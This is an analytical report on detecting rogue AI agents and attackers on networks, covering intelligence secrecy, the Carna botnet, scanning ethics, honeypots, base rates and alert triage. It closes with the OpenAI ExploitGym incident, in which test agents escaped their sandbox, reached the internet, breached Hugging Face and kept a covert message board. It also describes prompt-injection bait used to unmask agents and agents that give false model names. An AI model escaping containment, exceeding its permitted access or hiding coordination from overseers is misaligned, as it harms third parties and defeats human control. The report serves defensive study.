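An intelligence agency that publishes what it knows may lose access to its source. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence services had broken into the computers of Cozy Bear, the Russian group later blamed for the SolarWinds hack. The Dutch could also watch through a security camera as the hackers arrived for work. In 2014 they warned the Americans that the group was inside the State Department's network. If the United States had published an image from that camera as proof, the Russians could have cut off the access within hours.

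Classification also prevents people from using a warning. The engineer who could block an attack at a hospital probably has no security clearance, and can't copy an address from a secret document into the hospital's firewall. Agencies partly solve this with "tearline" reports, in which the text below a marked line omits the source and may circulate more widely, but someone has to write and approve that text while the attack continues.

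The NSA sometimes withholds information because it wants to use it. For years it knew about a serious flaw in Windows and, instead of telling Microsoft, built a hacking tool that exploited it. The agency warned the company only after someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and the WannaCry worm used the tool to spread in May. An agency that discovered how to break into a rival's AI systems would face the same choice between reporting the weakness and exploiting it.

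Keeping evidence secret also makes a claim easier to doubt. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures. It cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware but withheld other evidence to protect its sources. North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, and some independent security researchers also doubted the claim. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. This would explain the government's confidence, but sceptics still could not examine the evidence.

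### Publishing a part of the evidence

Governments have found several ways to release something useful without exposing the source.

In May 2023 the NSA and partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint advisory describing how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was hiding in critical infrastructure. The advisory listed commands the intruders had typed and other indicators, so a power company could search its own logs for them. Microsoft published its findings the same day. A company that found a match could confirm the intrusion, but not that China was behind it. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

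Outsiders have less to check when a government blames an attacker without publishing its evidence. In April 2021 the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds hack, which Russia denied, but didn't publish the intelligence behind its conclusion. The day it made the accusation, American agencies issued an advisory on five software flaws that the Russian service was exploiting. Organisations could fix those flaws whether or not they believed the attribution.

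A criminal case can make much more evidence public. In 2018 US prosecutors released a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack, WannaCry and a bank theft. They used records from about 100 search warrants to trace links between email accounts, malware and internet addresses. Outsiders could follow the argument and compare parts of it with their own data. But the complaint came almost four years after the Sony attack, and North Korea responded that Park didn't exist.

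### Could it reveal dangerous AI activity?

Outside instruments would miss an AI agent that escaped inside a foreign state laboratory but stayed on a closed network. An intelligence agency might already have hacked that network. It might also overhear officials discussing the accident, which could be easier than recognising the agent's traffic. The best argument for relying on states is that nobody else has comparable access.

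The argument is weaker for an agent that spreads across the open internet. Section 702 requires a foreign target, and a program with no known operator doesn't provide one. If the agent rented servers in the United States, it would also be in the blind spot Nakasone described. The hosting company or the owner of a hacked server would probably have better records than the NSA. The government might be able to compel some of these companies to help, but only after it knew whose communications to ask for.

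Collecting more traffic in the hope of finding such an agent would affect everyone whose traffic was included. The precedent is also poor. After 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and in 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Network records might still be useful against AI agents, which may leave more regular traces than terrorists do, but given that record, supporters should have to show what the extra collection would detect.

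The risk of abuse is well documented. The FBI searched Section 702 data for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center. Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) reports that in 2023 PCLOB found the programme posed "significant privacy and civil liberties risks".

Its 2026 report is more favourable. FBI searches for Americans fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, and 98.5% of those made between April and November 2024 followed the rules. But President Trump had removed three of the board's members in 2025, leaving only one, and the staff published the report without a vote by a full board. The Cato Institute therefore dismisses it as the work of a single member. The compliance figures come largely from government audits and may well be accurate, but they are less informative about foreigners.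 Foreigners would also gain nothing from the proposed warrant rule, which covers searches of Americans' data.

Even a correct finding might not persuade a government that denies an accident, but the agency's own government could still use it to warn allies, protect its networks or raise the matter privately. Persuading other countries would take evidence they could examine. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States publicised secret intelligence about the plan. Russia denied having such a plan and several European governments doubted that an invasion was coming, but commercial satellite images let anyone see the troops gathering at the border.

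An agency that learned of a runaway agent could similarly publish a domain the agent had used and the dates when it was active. Researchers could look for it in passive DNS, and companies could search their own logs without learning how the agency had found it. This wouldn't work for an agent that had never left the laboratory's network.

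## The Carna botnet and the legal and ethical limits of measurement

Researchers outside government also face limits on what they may measure. In 2012 an anonymous researcher ignored these limits by breaking into about 420,000 routers and similar devices and using them to map the internet. The researcher named this botnet Carna, after a Roman goddess.

The author's account, *Internet Census 2012*, explains that the project grew out of a joke about trying the username "root" and the password "root" on random addresses. The results suggested that at least 100,000 devices would let anyone in. A device trying ten addresses a second would find another open one in about an hour. If each new device joined the search, the number searching would double every hour and reach 100,000 in under 17 hours.

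The author took some precautions. The program ran at the lowest priority, disappeared when the device restarted, and left a file with an explanation and an email address. It avoided industrial control systems and ignored the traffic passing through the devices. But the owners hadn't agreed to any of this, and the botnet used their connections for months. It also switched off remote login to keep out Aidra, a malicious botnet that was taking over the same devices. Owners who relied on remote login would have lost it until the next restart.

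Between June and October 2012, 420 million addresses answered pings and another 36 million had at least one open port. A further 141 million seemed to be behind firewalls, and 729 million had only a name in the DNS. On the broadest count, about 1.3 billion addresses were in use and 2.3 billion showed no sign of use. The author also identified about 1.2 million devices with a default password or none, the same weakness Mirai exploited four years later.

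### Checking the data

In March 2013 the author published nine terabytes of logs, which were at first the only evidence that the census had happened. CAIDA's *Carna Botnet Scans* describes a search of its telescope's recordings for the type of probe the botnet used. The number of these probes had risen sharply between April and September 2012, as the logs implied. CAIDA had held this evidence for months but looked for it only after the author's announcement.

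CAIDA also found errors in the logs, which listed many of the telescope's unused addresses as accepting web connections. The bots had sent four kinds of packet to each address, but in these cases the packet for port 80, which unencrypted websites use, never reached the telescope. CAIDA suspects that web proxies near some of the bots intercepted it and replied. It estimates that this could affect about 3% of two sets of logs, but not the published maps.

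The ping results look better. Maan (2014) compared them with local measurements of a block of 65,536 addresses and found that about 94% matched, but this comparison covers only one block.

Researchers disagreed about whether to use the data. Rapid7's *Internet Census 2012 Thoughts* (2013) credited the botnet's author with good intentions. *An ethical examination of the Internet Census 2012 dataset* (Dittrich, Karir and Carpenter, 2014) concluded that no academic ethics board would have approved the methods, which broke computer-trespass laws around the world. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) questioned any academic use of the data without an ethics board's permission, because the people it might identify hadn't consented. It also raised the concern that researchers went further every year because colleagues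 praised them and hardly anyone objected.

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) adds the practical objection that researchers could legally run their own scans and get better data. The census might still help someone who needs to know what the internet looked like in 2012, but its technical problems often make it unsuitable even for that.

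Malécot and Inoue examined only the Carna scans that reached their own network telescope, but they realised that the source addresses still amounted to a list of devices with easily guessed passwords. They kept the list secret while they looked for an ethical way to deal with it.

### Scanning without a botnet

In August 2013, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) showed in *ZMap* that one ordinary server could do much the same job as the Carna botnet. Their program sends up to 1.4 million probes a second and can check one port across all public IPv4 addresses in under 45 minutes, compared with the hour or so that Carna's author claimed.

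Older scanners were slow partly because they kept track of every address they had tried. ZMap calculates its next target from the last one:

next = g × current mod p

Here p is 2³² + 15, a prime slightly larger than the number of IPv4 addresses, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. For a suitable g, repeatedly multiplying by g mod p produces every value from 1 to p − 1 exactly once before returning to the start. With p = 7 and g = 3, for example, the sequence from 1 is 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1. ZMap only has to store g, the starting value and the current value. It skips the few values that are too large to be addresses.

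The scrambled order also spreads out the probes, so at full speed a network with 256 addresses receives one about every ten seconds instead of all 256 at once.

ZMap can recognise genuine replies without keeping a list of those it is waiting for. It calculates a code from each target's address and a secret key, and puts the code in parts of the probe that a genuine reply has to reflect. Mirai's unusual sequence numbers served a similar purpose, but without a secret key, so researchers could recognise them.

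*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that a scan with one probe per address misses about 2.7% of web servers. Scanning from two or three places helps more than sending extra probes from one place, because the network often loses the extra probes along with the first. Unusual ports cause a much larger gap, since only 3% of services that use HTTP, the basic web protocol, run on its standard port, 80.

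### The customs of scanning

Nobody can ask the owners of billions of addresses for permission to scan them, so ZMap's creators recommended rules for researchers. They should identify themselves in the scanning machine's DNS name and on a web page at its address. They should explain the purpose of the scan, let people opt out easily, and scan no more than the research requires. They should also warn their own network's administrators, who will receive the complaints.

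The team ran about 200 scans in a year and heard from 145 recipients. Most politely reported a possible infection or asked to be left out of future scans. Fifteen were hostile, and two responded with denial-of-service attacks. On request, the team excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals, which made up only 0.11% of public addresses.

Reducing the trouble a scan causes can conflict with being open about it. For its largest survey, the team slowed each scan to twelve hours and spread the probes over 64 source addresses to cause fewer false alarms. The team recognised that this could also hide the scan from administrators who wanted to know about it.

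The customs have become harder to rely on as scanning has grown. In the first quarter of 2024, ZMap accounted for 35.4% of the TCP scanning packets that reached Merit's telescope. Security companies and cloud providers sent most of them, and none of the 100 networks with the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university. Someone who doesn't want to be scanned has to ask each scanning organisation separately. Criminals use ZMap too, including the operators of some Mirai variants. ZMap normally marks its packets with the number 54321, but the mark identifies only the program, and a modified copy can leave it out.

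### Three choices under the Menlo Report

Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted the ethics of medical research to computing. The report was funded by the US Department of Homeland Security and has four principles:

- Respect for persons means seeking informed consent and considering people whom the research affects indirectly.
- Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits, and reducing the harms.
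- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, and not picking on a group because it is convenient.
- Respect for law and public interest means checking which laws apply, being open about methods and taking responsibility for the results.

Suppose a university wants to record traffic on a busy link to look for hijacked machines. The recordings could include private messages and passwords. *The Menlo Report* accepts that nobody can ask millions of users for consent. An ethics board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Beneficence is a reason to keep only addresses and times, if those are enough, and to delete them when the work is done. Justice is a reason not to record only student dormitories just because their traffic is the easiest to get. The fourth principle requires a separate legal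 check, because an ethics board can't waive wiretap law.

Researchers also have to decide whether to watch an infected machine without warning its owner. In January 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, registered two domains that a botnet called Torpig was about to use. They controlled the botnet for ten days and received 70 gigabytes of data from infected machines, including logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial and commercial institutions. They didn't try to disable the malware because they feared unforeseen effects. They gave the data to internet providers and law enforcement so that victims could get help.

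This seems defensible because the stolen passwords were going to the researchers instead of the criminals. Researchers who only observe don't give victims that protection, so they have more reason to warn them quickly. A short delay may be justified if a warning would alert the attacker. Difficulty finding individual owners is a weaker excuse, because researchers can often notify the owners' internet providers instead.

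Sending a command that cleans an infected computer could help its owner most, but it means changing a stranger's machine. In 2008 researchers at the security company TippingPoint could have shut down the Kraken botnet, which had 400,000 machines, but chose not to. One of them compared intervening to breaking a second window to follow a burglar into a house. The BBC did intervene in 2009, when it bought the use of a botnet for a television programme, left messages on the infected computers and disabled the malware. A law firm said this probably broke Britain's Computer Misuse Act, while the BBC argued it was in the public interest.

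In April 2011 a US court let the government take over the control servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The replacement server sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the malware. Coreflood ran again after every reboot, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Within about ten days, daily contacts from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The FBI deleted the malware only where owners agreed in writing, which covered about 19,000 computers belonging to 24 victims.

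The FBI went further with PlugX, a spying tool used by hackers working for China. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned address that had been used to control the malware, and found that the malware had a command to delete itself. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used that command under nine court warrants to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It tested the command beforehand and notified owners afterwards through their internet providers.

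Both operations had a court's approval and a clear benefit. Coreflood's stop command was easier to reverse, and the FBI asked owners before deleting anything. With PlugX, a judge's approval replaced the owners' consent, which is harder to reconcile with respect for persons, though many owners would never have answered a request. Testing reduced the risk of damage but couldn't cover every computer. The benefit could also be temporary, because this version of PlugX spread through USB drives, and an infected drive could reinfect a cleaned computer.

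Remote cleaning also works only if the malware accepts the command, and Conficker wouldn't have accepted it. An AI agent that copied itself between servers might have no delete command, so defenders would need help from each server's owner or hosting company.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the contents of other people's communications. One exception covers participants in the communication, and it probably protects honeypot operators who record what attackers send them. Another lets a network provider monitor traffic as needed to run its service or protect its property. A university's security team can therefore look for intruders on the university's network, but it is less clear that a researcher can use the same exception to collect data for a paper. The Pen Register Act applies similar rules to addresses and other routing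 information.

Under the Stored Communications Act, companies that serve the public can generally give researchers records such as addresses and times, but not the contents of messages. They can usually give either to the government only under a legal order, with the customer's consent or in an emergency. These laws favour monitoring by whoever already runs the network, so they reinforce the advantage of companies like Cloudflare and Microsoft.

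The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. This covers logging in with a guessed password, as Carna did, even one as obvious as "root". A scan that only checks whether a public port answers is generally considered lawful in the United States, but other countries may be stricter.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an IP address in a website's logs is personal data under EU law if the operator has a legal way to get the visitor identified, for example through the authorities and the internet provider. The court also accepted that a website may have a legitimate reason, such as defending itself against attacks, to keep such logs without consent. In 2025 it confirmed that the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

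Thomas and colleagues explain that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets scientists do research with data collected for another purpose if they take precautions, such as encrypting it and keeping as little as possible. If they can't contact everyone in the data, they may have to publish a description of what they hold and how they protect it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

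Legal protection for well-meaning researchers is patchy. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work that tests for or fixes security flaws and is designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. Belgium and Portugal have gone further and written protections into law, on conditions such as promptly reporting any flaw.

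Research on AI systems doesn't fully fit these rules, because a test for bias or dangerous answers may not count as a search for a security flaw. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It found that much of the difficulty came from terms of service that let companies ban researchers' accounts. The same year, hundreds of researchers asked AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise that covers only the systems of companies that adopt it. It wouldn't protect a researcher who broke into someone else's hijacked server to study an AI agent running there, but the server's owner could give permission.

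## Honeypots for AI attackers and the base-rate problem

Honeypot operators can study intruders without touching anyone else's machine, and can test whether an intruder is an AI agent. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, began running honeypots for this purpose in 2024. They have recorded millions of attacks and a handful of suspected agents.

### Bait for language models

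Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe deliberately vulnerable servers at ten addresses in various countries. Some had tempting names that suggested a government defence site, and the researchers made sure that Shodan and Censys listed them. Intruders came in through SSH, the standard way to control a server remotely by typing commands. The servers then tested them in four steps:

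1. The server adds a hidden instruction to text that every intruder receives, such as the login greeting or the output of a common command. This technique is called prompt injection. One such instruction asked any language model reading it to run a made-up command, "cat8193". Another version required the name of the first US president as a password.
2. An ordinary attack script ignores the instruction because it can't understand English. A language model may obey, since it receives the server's text along with its own task. Any visitor who obeys counts as a "potential" AI agent.
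3. The server asks the visitor to reveal its original instructions, for example in a poem about its purpose.
4. The researchers check the response times, because a curious person could also have followed the instruction. Their own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several. A visitor who obeys and is fast counts as "confirmed".

Speed alone wouldn't work, because most ordinary bots also respond in under 1.7 seconds.

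In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds to respond and was probably a person.

The latest totals on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard run to December 2025. They show 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, or about one per 1.2 million interactions. Three of the 14 were confirmed. The 14 came from seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses account for six of them, so there may have been fewer than seven attackers.

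### Agents that ignore the bait or never visit

These totals include an agent only if it visits one of Palisade's servers and obeys the hidden instruction. The espionage group that Anthropic caught had chosen its targets, so it had no reason to try a random server. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge this gap. They also don't try to count people who use AI tools but make the decisions themselves.

Newer models recognise the bait. In *Say Shibboleth*, a study by Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues published in November 2026, five models attacked a decoy containing a well-known prompt injection of the type Palisade had used. The injection was an instruction to report which model the agent was. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real name. In the 21 runs where the researchers could analyse the agents' reasoning, every agent identified the text as a prompt injection, and 12 also called the machine a honeypot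 or trap. Many still sent a blank or made-up answer, so Palisade's test, which only requires a visitor to obey, might have caught some of them.

The timing test may have become less reliable than the other test. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues published, the model Kimi-K3 took three to nine seconds to write each short text the server requested. By that test, Palisade's servers would have classified it as human.

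The new study's own traps present identification as part of the task. One decoy server withholds passwords until the visitor fills in a field naming its model. In the same comparison, agents gave their real names in 14 of 15 runs. The server also prompts visitors for short work notes, which the researchers compare with samples of each model's writing. Using both methods, they picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs. When told to give a false name, agents did so in 92% of runs, but the researchers still identified the model from its writing in 77% of those. Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how often the traps would mistake a person or a script for one.

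Whether an agent suspects a decoy depends partly on its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests of an attack program called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for and 19% of the time when it didn't. Deception can still work against agents. *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests in which planted prompts cut attackers' success by up to 91%. *Hacking the Hackers* (Horizon3.ai, 2026), which compared 21 models with 47 human testers, also found that decoys work on AI, but for different reasons than on people.

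*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes more aggressive decoys that attack the agent itself. They target ARTEX, an open-source attack agent that criminals also use. In laboratory tests, six of the decoys ran the defenders' code inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 runs. This could reveal much more about an attacker, but running code on someone else's machine without permission may break the same computer-trespass laws that Carna did.

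None of these studies gives a newer figure for the share of attackers that are AI agents. Pasquini and colleagues have put a few traps on the internet and caught real agents, including one running DeepSeek-V4.1, but call such findings sparse. Other honeypot totals can be misleading. *OllamaDrama* (2026) recorded 290,887 interactions in 84 days, but its decoys posed as AI servers, so it is a study of attacks on AI systems, whether by humans or AI agents. Palisade's rate is probably out of date because attack agents have become far more capable and easier to get since 2025.

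### A thousand false alarms for each real one

The base rate is the share of all observed events that are of the kind a detector is meant to find. When it is tiny, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose one session in a million is AI-driven, close to Palisade's figure. A detector catches 99% of those sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged session really is AI-driven:

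P(AI | alarm) = P(alarm | AI) × P(AI) / [P(alarm | AI) × P(AI) + P(alarm | not AI) × P(not AI)]

= 0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999)

≈ 0.00099

In a million sessions, the detector will probably catch the one AI agent but also flag about 1,000 of the other 999,999, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

The volume of traffic on the real internet makes this unworkable. GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors around the world, counted 279.5 million sessions in one week (*At The Edge Clear*, 2026). At the rates above, that week would produce about 277 true alarms and 279,500 false ones. If each alarm took five minutes to check, checking them all would take almost 600 people working full-time.

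Even if the detector caught every agent, nearly all of its alarms would still be false, because AI-driven sessions are so rare. If those sessions became a thousand times more common, about half of the alarms would be real without any change to the detector.

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, it raises about ten false alarms a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 or lower. AI sessions at one in a million are 20 times rarer than his intrusion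 records, so a detector would need a false-alarm rate of one in two million to match these results.

Palisade's bait comes close to this standard. It flagged only 14 of 16.6 million interactions, so even if all 14 were mistakes, its false-alarm rate would be under one in a million. The likely trade-off is a low detection rate, which nobody can measure without knowing how many agents visited.

### Why good detectors fail on live networks

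Researchers have built many anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few networks used them despite good laboratory results. Their reasons are worth testing against a newer method, in which a language model reads each alert and decides whether a person should see it. Hugging Face, for example, triages alerts this way.

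Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector often has only normal traffic to learn from. Language models have an advantage here because their training data includes descriptions of thousands of attacks, so they can recognise a variation on one. They may do less well when normal behaviour changes. Programming agents have recently begun to set off Sophos's rules for detecting intruders, and an older model might also mistake these agents for intruders.

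Network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common. A sudden large transfer may come from data theft or from a new backup system. A language model can tell the difference only if someone gives it the relevant facts, such as the backup schedule.

An anomaly detector also can't explain what an unusual event means. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap, and it is probably where language models help most. A model can read the commands behind an alert, look up the account that ran them and write an explanation that an analyst can check.

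Errors also do more harm in security than in online shopping, where a bad recommendation matters little. A false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be disastrous. Triage reduces the time spent on false alarms. If a model dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the GreyNoise example and kept 95% of the real ones, about 2,800 false alarms and 263 real ones would remain. Six or seven people could check them in a week. But the model would have dismissed 14 real attacks, perhaps with a convincing explanation for each.

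Testing is the hardest problem to avoid. Sommer and Paxson complained that researchers relied on old, artificial datasets because real traffic is too private to share, and a language model still needs testing on the network where it will work. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million harmless sessions without any false alarms. Attackers also adapt, and triage by a language model gives them a new way to attack because they control some of the text in the logs. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026), Pasquini and other researchers showed that attackers can manipulate telemetry to subvert the AI models that use it to manage computer systems. Attackers can also use prompt injection against the defender's model, as honeypots do against attacking agents.

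### Combining signals

A defender can also require two different signals before raising an alarm. The effect is easier to calculate with odds. In the example above, the odds that a session is AI-driven start at about one to a million. An alarm is 990 times as likely for an AI session as for any other (0.99 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds by 990:

- After one alarm, the odds are about 1 to 1,010.
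- After two independent alarms, they are about even.
- After three, they are about 970 to 1.

Requiring all the detectors to agree would miss few AI sessions, because three such detectors would still all flag 97% of them. But the calculation assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. If two of them measure how fast a visitor types, an ordinary script that wrongly triggers one will usually trigger the other, so the second alarm adds little evidence that the visitor is an AI.

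The table shows results for two detectors that each have the accuracy above and make some of the same mistakes. In every row, they catch about 98% of AI sessions.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 500 |

Even a 10% overlap removes most of the benefit that full independence would give. Language-model triage has the same weakness, because the model may flag a session for the same reason the rule did.

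Signals from different vantage points are more likely to be independent. A honeypot might record a visitor obeying a hidden instruction, while an AI company's logs show a customer's agent sending the same command at the same second. An ordinary script probably wouldn't cause both records. This comparison works only if an AI company hosts the attacker's model and agrees to cooperate. The Mirai researchers gained confidence in a similar way, by combining honeypot data with telescope records and victims' logs.

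### Seven outages in a week

In November 2026 many people thought they had spotted a pattern in a series of technical failures. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the dates and the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix, exposed during a server upgrade |
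| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States stopped for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures were delayed | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Music and app services failed | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
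| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

Rumours had already predicted a global blackout for 17 November. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that fact-checkers traced them to a planned test of the national emergency alert system. One video with over 57,000 likes mentioned an "AI takeover" as a possibility. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters that day he had "98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack". The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI agents hadn't caused its failure.

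Chance alone can produce such a week. Suppose outages big enough for the national news happen independently, twice a week on average. The number in any week then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events that occur at a steady rate. The probability of seven or more in a particular week is about 0.45%, or one in 220, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. It is higher still if the seven days can start on any day, as they did here on a Wednesday. People noticed this week because it was unusual, so the 21% is a fairer guide than the one in 220. The rate of two a week is an assumption, and at one a week such a cluster would be much rarer.

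Real outages aren't fully independent either, which makes clusters more common. Many organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed this patching for the NSA's outage. AI therefore contributed indirectly to at least one failure, without anyone using it to attack. People also pay more attention to small outages after a large one. A sign-in problem at Marriott became news after flights had stopped nationwide, though in a quiet month few people outside the company would have heard of it.

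Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report a real cyberattack, on an unclassified CIA system, but it isn't clear who was responsible. Government computers are attacked so often that one attack was likely to come to light around the time of the outages, so the timing is weak evidence of a common attacker. Finding the same stolen password, control server or malware in several organisations' logs would be much stronger evidence, but only those organisations could look for it.

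## The Hugging Face intrusion: detection by the victim

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without OpenAI's knowledge. In July 2026 the two companies found the same stolen credentials in their investigations and realised that they were investigating the same attack.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, found Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked online, and broke into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

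### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the intrusion was discovered "earlier this week", so probably on Monday 13 July or later. The agents had obtained internal credentials by about 05:00 UTC on Saturday 11 July, so they probably had about two days or more before they were discovered. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may therefore have delayed the discovery.

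Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the correlation between several of them revealed the break-in. The disclosure gives no figure for false alarms, so this one success doesn't show how reliable the method is.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

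noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from a fuller report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Of roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 took place on 11 July. Another 3,779 date from 9 July, before the break-in, so the reconstruction evidently included some of the agents' preparations elsewhere.

Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know which model or whose. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight one that had no rules. It didn't suggest that the attack came from an AI company's own safety test. The following week, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the company still hadn't publicly attributed the attack.

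### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's first internal alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

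On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, which OpenAI doesn't name. As Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had, because of the attack. Two further indicators then turned out to match:

| Indicator | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation |
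|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Among the agents' stored files | Two already revoked after the attack |
| Account at the third company | The agents' storage place | Appeared in the evidence |
| Hostname | OpenAI's own package server | Appeared in the evidence |

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some of them in public places, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. Two unrelated attackers would be much less likely to also share a storage account and a server.

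Hugging Face couldn't identify the attacker from its records because the agents had worked through leaked accounts and other companies' services. It's unclear why OpenAI's hostname didn't lead Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. The name may not have been recognisable, or OpenAI may have looked like another victim whose server the attacker was using.

OpenAI's alert concerned only its internal systems. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which contained the answer. But the test had launched tens of thousands of agents, and apparently nobody had searched their transcripts for Hugging Face before 20 July.

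### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had first written a file to the package server on 20 April. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and the server gradually became an improvised message board. OpenAI's staff then came across the problem three times before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
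- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package server, responders found that someone had created an unauthorised account and gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used.

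The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, even though responders had found it more than a week earlier. The monitoring had worked on 27 June, but the people who saw the result treated it as a side effect of a hacking test, in which scanning is normal.

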